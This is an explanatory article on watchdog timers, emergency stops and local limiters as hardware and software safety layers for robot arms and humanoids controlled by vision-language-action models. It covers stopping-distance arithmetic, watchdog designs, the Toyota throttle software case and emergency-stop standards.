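# Watchdogs, emergency stops and local governors as safety layers for robots and other physical AI systems

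## What do watchdogs, emergency stops and local governors do?

Watchdogs, emergency stops and local governors are protective devices that sit below or beside a robot's main controller and can stop or restrain the robot when that controller fails. A watchdog is an independent timer that triggers a reset or a stop unless the controller it supervises signals correctly and on time. An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers, usually with a red button, to end or avert danger, and it holds until a person resets it. A local governor is a limiter close to the motors that caps or rejects the higher controller's commands. No standard defines "local governor", and robot manuals mostly use the word "limits". Industry relied on such devices long before robots ran on learned models. They matter to AI safety because physical AI now puts learned models in control of robot arms, humanoids and other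 machines that can injure people, and engineers cannot check such a model line by line as they would a timer.

Suppose a robot arm at a workbench is moving a tool towards a box of screws when a person leans over the box. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, is steering the arm. The tool travels at 1 m/s and the arm can brake at 5 m/s². The arm's effective moving mass, the mass that a person in its way would have to stop, is 10 kg, so its kinetic energy is ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules.

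Suppose first that the computer running the VLA freezes. The watchdog stops receiving its heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence means that something has failed, and stops the arm. Franka Robotics, a German maker of research arms, documents this type of timeout in its *Minimum system and network requirements*. Its arm is meant to receive a command every millisecond and stops after 20 misses in a row. Until then, it continues the planned motion at constant acceleration or, if the outside computer commands torques directly, repeats the last torques it received. An arm accelerating at 5 m/s² would gain 0.1 m/s in those 20 ms.

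If the VLA instead runs on schedule but fails to detect the person, its heartbeat stays regular and a watchdog that checks only timing does nothing. A colleague can press the emergency stop, which brakes the arm and cuts its power, in an order that depends on the type of stop. This works only if someone is watching and can reach the button.

The VLA may also output a target half a metre away for the next instant, and the joints would race to get there. A local governor trims the command to a permitted step or refuses it. *StairVLA* (2026) describes simple limits of this sort on a laboratory arm, which could move no more than 5 cm and 0.20 radians per step, with no joint faster than 25° per second. One of the tasks ran at 20 commands per second, at which 5 cm a step still adds up to 1 m/s, so the joint limit has to slow the arm further. A governor that limits only speed would slow the arm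 but still let it move towards the person.

The governor is the oldest of these devices. Christiaan Huygens invented a centrifugal governor in the seventeenth century for windmills and water wheels, and James Watt adapted one to his steam engine in 1788. As the engine's shaft speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and throttle the steam. Much of the thinking behind the other two devices came from railways. France installed the first mechanical train stop in 1878, a trackside object that opened a valve on a train's brake line. The dead man's switch halts a locomotive when the driver lets go of it, and a watchdog timer similarly acts when a computer stops signalling. Spacecraft carry a similar device, the command-loss timer, which restarts with each command from Earth and begins recovery measures if none arrives in time. In factories, early emergency circuits disconnected the machine from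 its power supply through relays and contactors. A fault in the circuit could disable that protection, so designers developed the dedicated safety relay, first sold by the German company Pilz.

### Hazards, safe states and safety functions

The international machine safety standard ISO 12100, as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and harm as physical injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A moving tool is a hazard even when no one is near it.

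A safe state is a condition that the machine can reach and hold without endangering anyone. For the bench arm, it is usually standstill with the brakes on. A safety function is a control system task whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm if the heartbeat fails or keeping its speed at or below 1 m/s near people. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the emergency stop among the safety functions required by the standard for industrial robots. It also lists speed limits, range limits and force sensing among the protective measures for robots that share space with people.

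A device is safety-rated if it was designed and assessed to a stated reliability under a functional safety standard. The testing company TÜV SÜD's certificate for the Franka Research 3 arm gives a performance level of d, on a scale from a to e. A speed clamp that a research team writes into its own control script may usually do the same job, but nobody has worked out how often it fails.

These definitions concern people. ISO 12100 excludes risks to property (ISO, 2010), so a robot arm that hits an empty bench and breaks a gearbox has caused no harm under that standard. The devices also protect the machine, however. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, defines the emergency stop function to cover damage to machinery as well as hazards to people, and torque and position limits protect the joints whether or not anyone is nearby.

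A limit that protects the robot does not necessarily protect people. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists limits that make the Research 3 arm abort its motion if a command breaks them, including 3.0 m/s for tool speed and 9.0 m/s² for tool acceleration. These limits describe what the arm can do. At 3 m/s, the example arm would carry 45 joules of kinetic energy, nine times as much as at 1 m/s, without breaching any of them.

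### From planner to motor

Current AI robots have several layers of control. A planner turns a request into steps, and a policy, the learned model that turns observations into robot commands, carries them out. In the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the planner is a vision-language model that passes each step in ordinary words to the policy, a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a later planner that calls the VLA as a software tool. The policy's commands are nearly always positions, according to Zhang and Deng's survey of robot learning, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). A joint controller compares each target position with the actual one and computes a torque, and the motor drive regulates the current that produces that torque.

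Each layer runs faster than the one above it. Helix 02, the model that controls the American company Figure's humanoid robots, is one example. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 reasons slowly about goals, System 1 turns camera images and touch into joint targets 200 times a second, and System 0 sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Figure gives no rate for System 2, but VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* reports about 7 to 9 times a second for the first Helix, from February 2025.

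| Layer | Output | Usual rate (Zhang and Deng) | Helix 02 (Figure) | Protective device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | steps of the task | – | slow (7–9 Hz in the first Helix) | none |
| Policy | target positions | 5–50 Hz | 200 Hz | watchdog on its computer |
| Joint controller | torques or actuator commands | up to 1 kHz | 1 kHz | local governor on what enters or leaves it; a second watchdog |
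| Motor drive | motor current | higher still | – | emergency stop, which acts on the drive or its supply |

In most VLA robots, the top control layer runs more slowly than Helix's. *WB-WAM* (2026) ran a Unitree G1 humanoid with actions at 20 Hz, a tracking policy at 50 Hz and motor commands at 500 Hz.

The emergency stop belongs at the bottom of the control stack because a stop routed through the policy would fail along with the policy. For the same reason, a watchdog needs its own route to the drive. A governor has to sit below the last component that it does not trust. In Helix 02 that means below System 0, which is itself a neural network, trained in simulation, that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure credits System 0 with keeping every motion safe and stable and mentions no separate limiter beneath it. The evidence for that stability is thin, because Figure published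 neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind its video, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's warehouse humanoid, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop, then an external safety controller, but fell over when communication failed. Agility then put a separate safety computer on board to step in if the main controller "had a software bug or made a bad decision". The company still judged this insufficient for people working around Digit and keeps every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

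### Why not let the policy do it?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can detect people, which a timer cannot, and it can be trained to stop for them, but that training may not be enough on its own.

One problem is that AI policies run more slowly than the robot controllers they feed. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) puts most vision-language-action models at 3 to 10 Hz, while industrial robot controllers need inputs at 500 Hz or more, with no missed deadlines. Developers bridge the gap with action chunks, in which the policy predicts a series of movements from one set of images and the robot plays them back. Zhang and Deng describe the policy as blind during playback. In *Language-Forcing* (2026), a humanoid executes 0.4 s of movement before it requests a new chunk, which takes another 91 ms on average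 to compute. In *CLIFT* (2026), which fine-tuned a Google model for a humanoid, each chunk lasts 1.6 s and the robot replans only at the end of it.

Only the joint controller responds to events during an action chunk, and it responds to an obstacle by pushing against it. The torque grows with the gap between the commanded and actual positions "until something yields or a limit trips", as Zhang and Deng put it. If the obstacle is a person's forearm, the limit must trip before the forearm is injured.

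In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects task success, mainly in simulation. They had VLAs handle objects moving at 0.1 m/s and added a computing delay of 100 ms, during which such an object moves 1 cm. Success fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. These figures don't directly measure injuries, but a person's hand moves much faster than 0.1 m/s. The paper also gives a formula for the average age of the images an action is based on: (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where the robot executes H actions per chunk and the model takes L steps to compute. With the figures from *Language-Forcing* (20 actions of 20 ms each and 91 ms of computing), the average age is about 0.28 s.

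Engineers can reduce delay. *vla.cpp* (2026) ran the same small VLA on a UR10e industrial arm with four computing set-ups, and the round trip took from 111 ms to 3,653 ms. On the slowest set-up, each new series of movements starts from a picture more than three and a half seconds old. Helix already produces targets at 200 Hz. The objection about speed is weakening year by year, but it is not the only objection.

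The remaining objection is that the policy would have to catch its own errors. If it fails to recognise the person, the same error that sends the arm forward also keeps it from braking, and if its computer freezes, control of the arm and protection for the person fail together. A large network also has far too many possible inputs to test them all, whereas a timer has only a handful of states. A policy that slows down for people is still worth having, and may well prevent most of the dangerous moments, but it shouldn't be the last safeguard between the tool and the person.

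### The reaction-time budget

Any stop takes up time in four stages. Detection is the time until a sensor, timer or human registers that something is wrong. Decision is the time until the logic (or the human) settles on a stop. During actuation relays open, brakes engage or the drive begins to apply reverse torque. Only then does braking start, and through all the earlier stages the arm may travel on at full speed. For speed v and deceleration a:

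stopping distance = v × (detection + decision + actuation time) + v² / 2a

Braking sets a minimum stopping time and distance for the example arm. Stopping from 1 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 1/5 = 0.2 s and covers 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 m. No watchdog or button can shorten this, so the tool would hit a person 8 cm away even if the other three stages took no time.

The devices differ in the earlier stages. A timeout of 20 ms, like Franka's, adds 2 cm of travel, for a total of 12 cm plus whatever the relays and brakes need. If stopping is left to a policy with the timing of *Language-Forcing*, a person who appears just after a chunk begins may wait 0.49 s for the first command that takes them into account. If the arm keeps moving while the model computes, it covers 49 cm in that time and needs 59 cm in all. If a bystander takes a full second to see the danger and hit the button, the arm travels a metre before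 it starts to brake. At this speed, the emergency stop will therefore seldom prevent a first blow from close by. It is more useful for ending harm already under way, such as when an arm keeps pressing someone against the bench.

A governor acts on every command, without waiting for a fault. Halving the tool's top speed to 0.5 m/s cuts the braking distance from 10 cm to 2.5 cm, halves the distance travelled during any delay, and lowers the energy in a collision from 5 joules to 1.25. The drawback is that the robot is slower all the time, even when nobody is near it.

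## How does a watchdog notice that a controller has failed?

A watchdog timer counts down, and the program it supervises must reset it before it reaches zero. Engineers call this kicking the watchdog. The timer detects only the kicks, not what the program is computing, so its usefulness depends on how hard it is for a broken program to keep kicking it.

### Four kinds of watchdog

*Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, from Analog Devices, which sells watchdog chips, describes four watchdog designs and the grades that IEC 61508-2 allows them. IEC 61508-2 is the hardware part of the general functional safety standard for electronic systems. The grades are for diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that a system's own checks detect. Texas Instruments' *Integrating Voltage Monitoring for Safe Power Implementation*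 (2024) lists them as low (60% to just under 90%), medium (90% to just under 99%) and high (99% or more).

A simple timeout watchdog accepts a kick at any moment before its deadline. It catches a program stuck in a loop, or an interrupt routine (a short piece of code that briefly suspends the main program) that never returns, but it misses a program that skips half its work and kicks early. The standard requires the timer to have its own clock and gives this type of watchdog a low rating. Many microcontrollers have a watchdog on the same chip, but a fault in the chip can disable both the program and the watchdog, so Analog Devices recommends a separate one.

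A windowed watchdog also treats a kick that comes too early as a failure. If a control loop takes 10 ms, the window might open at 8 ms and close at 12 ms. A program that skips several routines, or gets stuck in a short loop that contains the kick, trips the timer. Adding the window raises the grade to medium. The window does not catch a program that runs its routines in the wrong order but finishes on time.

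Program-flow monitoring checks that routines run in the right order. Each routine adds a marker to a list when it runs. After the last routine, the program compares the list with the expected one and kicks the watchdog only if they match. Combined with a time window, this method is given the high grade. Its weakness is that the processor being checked makes the comparison, and it may still be able to compare two lists when it can no longer calculate correctly.

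In a question-and-answer watchdog, the controller has to calculate each kick. The Analog Devices chip holds an 8-bit number, which the controller must read, transform by a fixed rule and send back inside the time window. The number then changes, going through all 255 non-zero values in a scrambled order, so a stuck controller that repeats one byte would be right for only one of them. The standard's table doesn't list this design. Analog Devices argues that it covers more than program-flow monitoring because it shows that the processor can still calculate. That is plausible, but a working answer routine doesn't prove that the code around it works.

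| Watchdog | Faults it adds to the catch | Faults it still misses | Highest grade in IEC 61508-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timeout | program stuck or too slow | too fast, skipped work, wrong order | low |
| Windowed | program too fast | wrong order at the right time | medium |
| Windowed with program-flow monitoring | routines missing or out of order | wrong calculation in the right order | high |
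| Question and answer | processor that no longer calculates correctly | wrong results elsewhere in the program | no row of its own |

These grades are upper limits and apply only to faults in the program sequence. For designs outside the table, Analog Devices says that only fault insertion, or deliberately causing faults, can validate a claimed coverage. For their master's thesis with Volvo Group, *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) built an emergency stop on two different processors and gave each one typed commands for injecting faults. The commands cover memory, processor self-tests and disagreement between the processors, but none hangs the program, which is the fault the watchdogs are meant to catch.

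### Where the kick has to come from

A robot's control computer runs many tasks side by side. One might read the joint sensors, another fetch actions from the policy, and a third send targets to the drives. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (Koopman, 2014) gives the main rule that every task must contribute to the kick. In the simplest version, each task sets a flag when it finishes a cycle. One routine checks the flags, and if all of them are set, it kicks the watchdog and clears them. If any flag stays unset, the routine doesn't kick the watchdog and the timer runs out.

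A watchdog kicked from a timer interrupt may not detect that the main program has failed, because a hardware clock calls the interrupt routine at regular intervals whatever the main program is doing. Even if every task has stopped, the routine still kicks the watchdog, which never trips. Koopman cites the British motor industry's MISRA guidelines, which state that a watchdog "should never be kicked from an interrupt routine". *Intended Use of the Watchdog*, guidance from the chip maker Microchip, allows an exception for an interrupt routine that first checks flags from the various parts of the program.

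Koopman also warns against kicking the watchdog only from the lowest-priority task. That task runs only when the others leave it time, so if an important task stops, the lowest-priority task gets more time and kicks the watchdog more reliably.

### The case of Toyota's throttle software

This mistake came up in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), in which an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages over the crash of a 2005 Camry that, according to the plaintiffs, had accelerated by itself. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's throttle code with three other engineers over about 18 months. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe a program of 24 tasks in which a timer interrupt kicked the watchdog. The design also tolerated processor overloads of up to 1.5 s and discarded most of the operating system's error codes.

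Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped. The watchdog caught one. Another eight led, through other mechanisms, to a stalled engine or a throttle cut, four of them only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

The task at the centre of the trial, "Task X", turned the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle command. A separate motor control task read that command and moved the throttle. If Task X stopped, the motor control task kept running on schedule, using the last command it had. All five of the program's fail-safe modes were part of Task X, so they stopped with it. In one test, a car set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

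Barr concluded that the death of Task X more likely than not caused the crash, according to a trial report by the vehicle safety research firm Safety Research & Strategies (2013). He acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because a restart erases the evidence.

NASA had reached a different conclusion two years earlier. According to a release by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), first issued in February 2011, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and found no electronic flaw that could cause the large throttle openings behind dangerous high-speed incidents. Sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats remained the only known causes. Barr replies that NASA worked from wrong information. For example, he says NASA had heard that the main processor's memory corrected its own errors, but it did not. NASA had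 also heard that the program used 41% of its stack memory, while Barr calculated 94%. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that the road safety agency had made it very hard for outside experts to see how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

A later article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, published in 2016, called Barr's theory of the crash "not credible". Its author had not seen the source code and had since worked for several carmakers. Much of the dispute concerns a check on a second processor. If Task X stopped and the driver then pressed or released the brake, this check would force the throttle to idle after about 200 ms and stall the engine about 3 s later. Barr says that if the driver already had a foot on the brake when the task stopped, even lightly, the check did nothing until the driver took that foot off completely.

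The cause of the crash remains in dispute, but the finding about the watchdog is better supported because it rests on the code and on tests in which engineers observed individual tasks fail. Koopman, like Barr, testified for the plaintiffs, but his rule about the kick does not depend on the case, because MISRA had published it in 1995.

### Why a reset is not yet a safe state

A reset restarts the software but doesn't by itself stop an arm that is already moving. While the computer boots, the motors' behavior depends on how the drive responds to having no commands. When the program comes back, it may resume the task even if someone has leaned over the bench in the meantime. If the fault is permanent, the computer may restart, move the arm and fail again.

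A robot's watchdog therefore needs a path to the motors that works without the failed computer, and a latch that prevents motion until someone has dealt with the fault. The next section explains how the motors then stop. Wen and Tan's design has most of this logic, though it only switches indicator outputs and was never connected to a machine. When a watchdog resets one processor, that processor restarts in a safe condition and repeats its self-tests. By then the other processor has failed to receive the first one's messages and entered a fault state that only a manual reset clears.

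The right reaction to a failure depends on the machine. Barr argued that Toyota's second processor should have reset the engine computer instead of stalling the car, since a driver at speed would barely notice the reset. Nobody can press a reset button on a spacecraft, and Koopman credits a watchdog reset with saving the Mars Pathfinder mission. The bench arm can safely stand still, but it is unsafe for it to restart unattended. A robot that has to balance may fall over whether it stops or restarts.

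### Heartbeats between devices

The same principle works across a cable or a radio link. The sender transmits a heartbeat and the receiver runs the timer. The receiver cannot distinguish between a broken wire, a dead sender and a crashed program, but all three lead to a stop.

Checking only that messages arrive is a weak test, because a network buffer can repeat an old message indefinitely. Wen and Tan's two processors exchange a 32-bit message every 5 ms, containing a counter that increases by one each time, a pattern that changes with the counter, status flags and a checksum. The receiver rejects a message if its counter has not advanced as expected, and enters the fault state if no valid message arrives for 30 ms, the time for six messages. Safety fieldbuses, the networks that carry stop signals between safety-rated devices in factories, work in much the same way, with numbered messages,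 checksums and a timer in the receiver that switches the outputs to their safe values.

Motor drives commonly have their own command timeout. Franka's limit of 20 missed commands is the same kind of timeout one level above the drives, in the robot's controller. It protects the robot if an outside computer fails, but not if the robot's own controller hangs, so the drive needs a separate timer for that.

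A wireless stop button continuously transmits a message that nobody has pressed it, and the machine stops when the messages stop arriving. It works this way because a radio cannot open a circuit, which is how a wired button stops a machine. The robot therefore also stops if the handset's battery runs flat or the operator walks behind a steel cabinet that blocks the signal. Boston Dynamics' programming interface for its four-legged robot Spot applies the same method to software. A program that serves as a remote stop must check in within a set time, or Spot stops.

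A heartbeat can repeat the mistake of the timer interrupt. Programmers often send the heartbeat from its own thread, which runs independently of the rest of the program, so that heavy computation won't delay it. The thread then keeps transmitting after the computation has hung. The monitored computation should instead send the heartbeat itself each time it finishes.

### How long should the timeout be?

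The worst case for the bench arm, which moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², is a program that fails just after a kick, because the arm then moves unsupervised for the whole timeout. With a 50 ms timeout and a steady speed, it travels 5 cm before the watchdog detects the failure and another 10 cm while braking. The total is 15 cm, not counting any delay in the relays and brakes.

The fault may also accelerate the arm, for example by leaving a torque command stuck. At an acceleration of 10 m/s² the arm covers 6.25 cm in those 50 ms and reaches 1.5 m/s. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, it then needs 1.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.225 m to stop, and the total is about 29 cm. For a timeout T in seconds, the general formula for this arm is

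distance in metres = T + 5T² + (1 + 10T)²/10

| Timeout | Total at steady speed | Total if the fault accelerates the arm | Kinetic energy when braking starts (accelerating case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 11 cm | 13 cm | 6 J |
| 20 ms | 12 cm | 17 cm | 7 J |
| 50 ms | 15 cm | 29 cm | 11 J |
| 100 ms | 20 cm | 55 cm | 20 J |
| 200 ms | 30 cm | 130 cm | 45 J |

An engineer would start with the permitted distance and solve the formula for the timeout. If people keep at least 20 cm from the tool, the timeout can be 100 ms for a steady arm but only 29 ms for an accelerating one. This fits Koopman's requirement that the system stay safe even if any combination of tasks is dead for the whole timeout. His example of a bad choice is an 800 ms watchdog on a task that should run every 5 ms. The task is 795 ms late before the watchdog acts, and the bench arm would have covered 80 cm.

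A timeout that is too short causes false trips. Suppose the arm expects a command every millisecond and the network loses 1% of them at random. Three losses in a row then occur about once in a million commands, so a limit of three would stop the arm roughly every 17 minutes. Raising the limit to five would reduce this to about once in four months of continuous running. Real losses, however, tend to come in bursts, when an operating system pauses a program or a radio switches channels, so the designer has to measure the longest harmless burst and set the timeout just above it. If the arm could travel too far during that burst, the designer has to slow the arm or make the computer's timing more regular, rather than lengthen the timeout.

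Koopman recommends setting the timeout slightly longer than the period of the slowest task that contributes to the kick, to allow for normal variation. Wen and Tan's 50 ms timeout is long by that standard, since their program kicks the watchdog every millisecond. They call it a compromise for the prototype, and the 30 ms limit on messages between the processors would usually trigger first.

Some engineers would rather not use watchdogs. One reader of Koopman's post argued that they encourage sloppy code and that a random reset is unacceptable in, say, an aircraft's flap control. Another thought that 99.5% of embedded products could do without one, but made an exception for those on which lives depend. Koopman agrees that random resets are unacceptable, and treats every trip as an engineering failure that someone has to record and investigate. If false alarms are a worry, he prefers a very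 long timeout to having no watchdog. His position is better for a robot near people, because without a watchdog the arm could keep moving with no working controller. The record of trips is also useful, and In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* lists among newer requirements that a watchdog should time individual tasks and report which one hung.

### Late, stale and frozen: timing checks on a learned policy

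A learned policy is hard to supervise because it runs slowly and irregularly. In *vla.cpp* the round trip varied more than thirtyfold depending on the computer, so a timeout that suits one installation would trip constantly on another. Action chunks make supervision harder still. The humanoid in *CLIFT* plays 1.6 s of movement before it replans, so a watchdog that waited for the next chunk would need a timeout longer than that. In 1.6 s, the bench arm travels 1.6 m at 1 m/s. The computer that runs the policy therefore needs a faster heartbeat, tied to progress in the computation, and the joint controller needs a separate rule for an empty queue. The arm can hold the last command if it is a target position, but the controller has to replace a speed or torque command with a stop.

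A chunk can also be stale, which is harder to detect because the commands still arrive on time. The joint controller then behaves like Toyota's motor control task, which kept moving the throttle to a command that was no longer being updated. The remedy is to label each action with the time its camera image was taken, and to reject any action whose image is older than a set limit. In *Language-Forcing*, which uses 0.4 s chunks, the last action of each chunk is based on an image about 0.47 s old. A limit of 0.3 s would reject nearly half of every chunk, so the designer would have to shorten the chunks or slow the robot. The controller also has to empty the queue after a reset, or the arm will start with movements planned for a scene that has since changed.

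If the camera image freezes, the heartbeat stays regular because the camera driver keeps delivering the same picture and the policy keeps computing new actions from it. A time stamp that the computer adds on receiving the picture would also look fresh, so the stamp, or a counter like the one in Wen and Tan's messages, has to come from the camera itself. Comparing successive pictures also helps, since sensor noise makes two real exposures differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves.

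Commercial systems have begun to include such checks. NVIDIA's description of Halos for Robotics, a safety platform, includes a system that watches a warehouse through fixed cameras. The system discards events whose time stamps show a significant delay, and a separate monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and abnormal images. The decision to stop or slow a robot runs on a part of the chip with its own power and clock. These checks are important in NVIDIA's example because the system can switch off a forklift's own protective sensors while the cameras show nobody in the loading area. If the picture froze while the area was empty, the sensors would stay off even as a worker walked in. When the monitor raises an alarm, the forklift's sensors come back on. This description comes from the vendor and includes no figures for how often the monitor misses a fault or how long it takes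 to detect one.

None of these checks can detect a policy that sends wrong actions on time. If the model at the workbench mistakes a forearm for the edge of the box, its images are still recent, its actions are in order, and its computer would pass even a question-and-answer test.

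## What happens when an emergency stop is triggered?

A policy that sends wrong actions on time does not trip a watchdog, so a person nearby may have to notice the danger and press the emergency stop.

### From the button to the brakes

Most emergency stop buttons have a red, mushroom-shaped head on a yellow background. The head sits in front of two normally closed contacts, which are switches that conduct until someone presses the button. Each contact has its own loop of wire, and a small current flows through both loops while the robot is allowed to move. Pressing the head pushes the contacts apart through rigid parts rather than a spring, so the force of the hand can separate a stuck contact. A latch then holds the head down.

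Both loops run to a safety relay or, in a larger installation, to a safety controller, a programmable unit that also handles gates and scanners. If the current stops in either loop, the relay switches off two inputs on each motor drive. This activates safe torque off (STO), which prevents the motor from producing torque. A robot's motor turns only while transistors in the drive switch current through its windings in the right sequence, and STO blocks the signals to those transistors. The brakes in the joints then hold the arm. An electromagnet holds each brake open against a spring, so the spring closes the brake when the electromagnet's current stops.

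The computer running the VLA may keep sending targets, but the drives can't act on them. STO leaves the drives connected to their supply, so an electrician still has to isolate the robot before opening it. Without brakes, an unpowered arm would sink under its own weight.

The contacts are normally closed so that a cut cable, a loose plug or a dead power supply interrupts the current and stops the arm. If pressing the button instead closed a contact and sent a current to stop the arm, a forklift could cut the cable and nobody would find out until someone needed the button. The drawback of normally closed contacts is that a fault occasionally stops the arm when there is no danger.

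Two faults can prevent this arrangement from working. If something crushes the cable, its wires may touch and carry the current past the open contact. Many safety relays therefore send short test pulses down the two loops at different times, and a pulse that appears in the wrong loop reveals the short circuit. The contacts can also come loose from the back of the button, in which case they stay closed and pressing the head does nothing. Some manufacturers add another contact that opens if this happens.

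Contacts that switch large currents can weld together, because the arc between them melts the metal. Where a robot's motor supply runs through contactors, which are heavy-duty relays, designers put two in series so that one can still break the circuit if the other has welded. But if nobody notices the first weld, a later weld in the second contactor would disable the stop. Each contactor therefore has a small auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that cannot close while a main contact is welded. After a stop, the safety relay resets only if both auxiliary contacts have closed.

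The relay compares the two loops from the button in a similar way. If only one opens, the relay stops the robot and blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault. It compares the loops only when somebody presses the button, so a button that nobody has touched for two years may have a failed contact that the relay hasn't detected. Maintenance staff therefore have to press the button on a schedule.

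Releasing the button must not set the arm moving again. Under the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, releasing the device may only permit a restart, which then takes a deliberate action on a control meant for that purpose. The person who releases the button may be at a control panel, unable to see a colleague whose sleeve is caught in the gripper. Before a restart, the controller also has to clear its queue of actions, as it does after a watchdog reset.

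### Stop categories and drive functions

A machine can sometimes stop faster if its power is not cut immediately. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in motor drives, defines a matching drive function for each.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | A case that suits it |
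|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the motors lose power at once and the brakes stop the arm | safe torque off (STO) | a slow, light arm, or a drive that no longer follows its commands |
| 1 | the drive slows the motors, then removes power | safe stop 1 (SS1) | an arm moving fast or carrying a heavy part |
| 2 | the drive slows the motors and goes on holding them in position | safe stop 2 (SS2) | a short pause while someone reaches into the box |

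An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because the motors must have no power at the end of it.

If the bench arm's brakes take 60 ms to close, an arm moving at 1 m/s coasts for 6 cm in a category 0 stop before they grip. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes another 10 cm. In a category 1 stop, the drive starts slowing the arm immediately, so at the same deceleration the arm stops in 10 cm. The drive can also keep the arm on its planned path, whereas joints that brake separately may swing the tool sideways.

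*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) tested a system that tracked people with cameras and stopped a robot arm when anyone entered a high-risk zone. The system was designed for a stopping time of 400 ms, based on disconnecting the power. In the tests, the controller instead held the arm in its last position with the power on, and the average stop took less than 86 ms. The paper concludes that the robot is guaranteed to stop before a collision. That claim is too strong, because an average over 20 zone changes per test is weak evidence of how long the slowest stop could take. The measurements also left out the time the cameras took to detect the person, since timing began only when the system sent its warning.

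A Category 1 stop depends on a working drive to slow the arm. The simplest form of SS1 activates STO a fixed time after the stop begins, whether or not the arm has slowed. If that delay is 0.3 s for the bench arm and a faulty drive accelerates at 5 m/s² instead of braking, the arm travels 52 cm before STO acts and is then moving at 2.5 m/s, with 31 joules of kinetic energy. A better version of SS1 compares the arm's actual speed with the planned speed throughout the stop. With a tolerance of 0.1 m/s, it detects this fault and cuts the torque after 10 ms.

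SS2 also needs continued monitoring, because a motor holding an arm in place can still move it. After the arm stops, the drive checks the arm's position and removes power if it drifts too far. The Regulation requires the same monitoring for any stop that leaves the power on.

The bench arm's deceleration of 5 m/s² is a simplification. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, from the manuals of the Japanese robot maker Epson, gives separate curves for three speeds, three payloads and three arm extensions. An outstretched arm with a heavy part takes longer to stop than a folded, empty one. An integrator who measures the stopping distance in a convenient pose may therefore place the barrier too close to the arm.

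### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. A sensor or monitor triggers a protective stop, for example when a laser scanner detects a leg or a watchdog times out. The robot may then resume by itself once the area is clear, if the risk assessment allows it. A normal stop is the ordinary way to end work. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1:2025 (*Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*), has a separate clause for each of the three.

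The normal stop is a recent addition to the robot standards. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, it is meant for occasions such as the end of a shift and should not, for example, make the robot drop its load. It is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers routinely use the emergency stop to pause the robot, they subject its brakes and gears to repeated hard stops, and their colleagues can no longer tell from a pressed button that something has gone wrong.

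The standards require less reliability from the emergency stop than from the protective stop. The 2011 editions required performance level (PL) d for nearly all robot safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025, which covers complete robot installations, now sets defaults of PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, and designers must justify any departure from these with a fuller risk assessment. The emergency stop probably has the lower requirement because other safeguards should already have acted by the time anyone reaches for it. The Regulation describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

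In research on learned policies, the emergency stop is often the main protection. For example, a laboratory may run a VLA on an arm with no scanner, fence or safety-rated speed limit, even though the emergency stop's default grade is based on the assumption that such safeguards are present. The robot standard, ISO 10218-1, also doesn't cover many of the places where developers hope to use these robots. It applies to workplaces closed to the public and excludes consumer robots, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public.

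### How quickly can people press the button?

The bench arm travels a metre before braking if a person takes 1 s to see the danger and hit the button. Experiments suggest that someone who is busy with something else and has a hand away from the button takes about that long. Someone who is watching and ready can react three or four times as fast.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response into perceiving the movement, deciding to act and moving the hand. For the hand they use Fitts' law, which relates the time to the button's distance D and size S:

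movement time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

where I is a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. For a 4 cm button 60 cm away, this gives 0.28 to 0.47 s for the hand alone. The bench arm would cover 28 to 47 cm in that time.

In a pilot experiment, nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a button whenever it overran its target. They took about 0.40 s to react when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 0.25 s at 45 cm/s, because a fast overrun is easier to see. The arm still travelled further before stopping at the higher speed, covering 10.9 cm compared with 6 cm at the lower speed.

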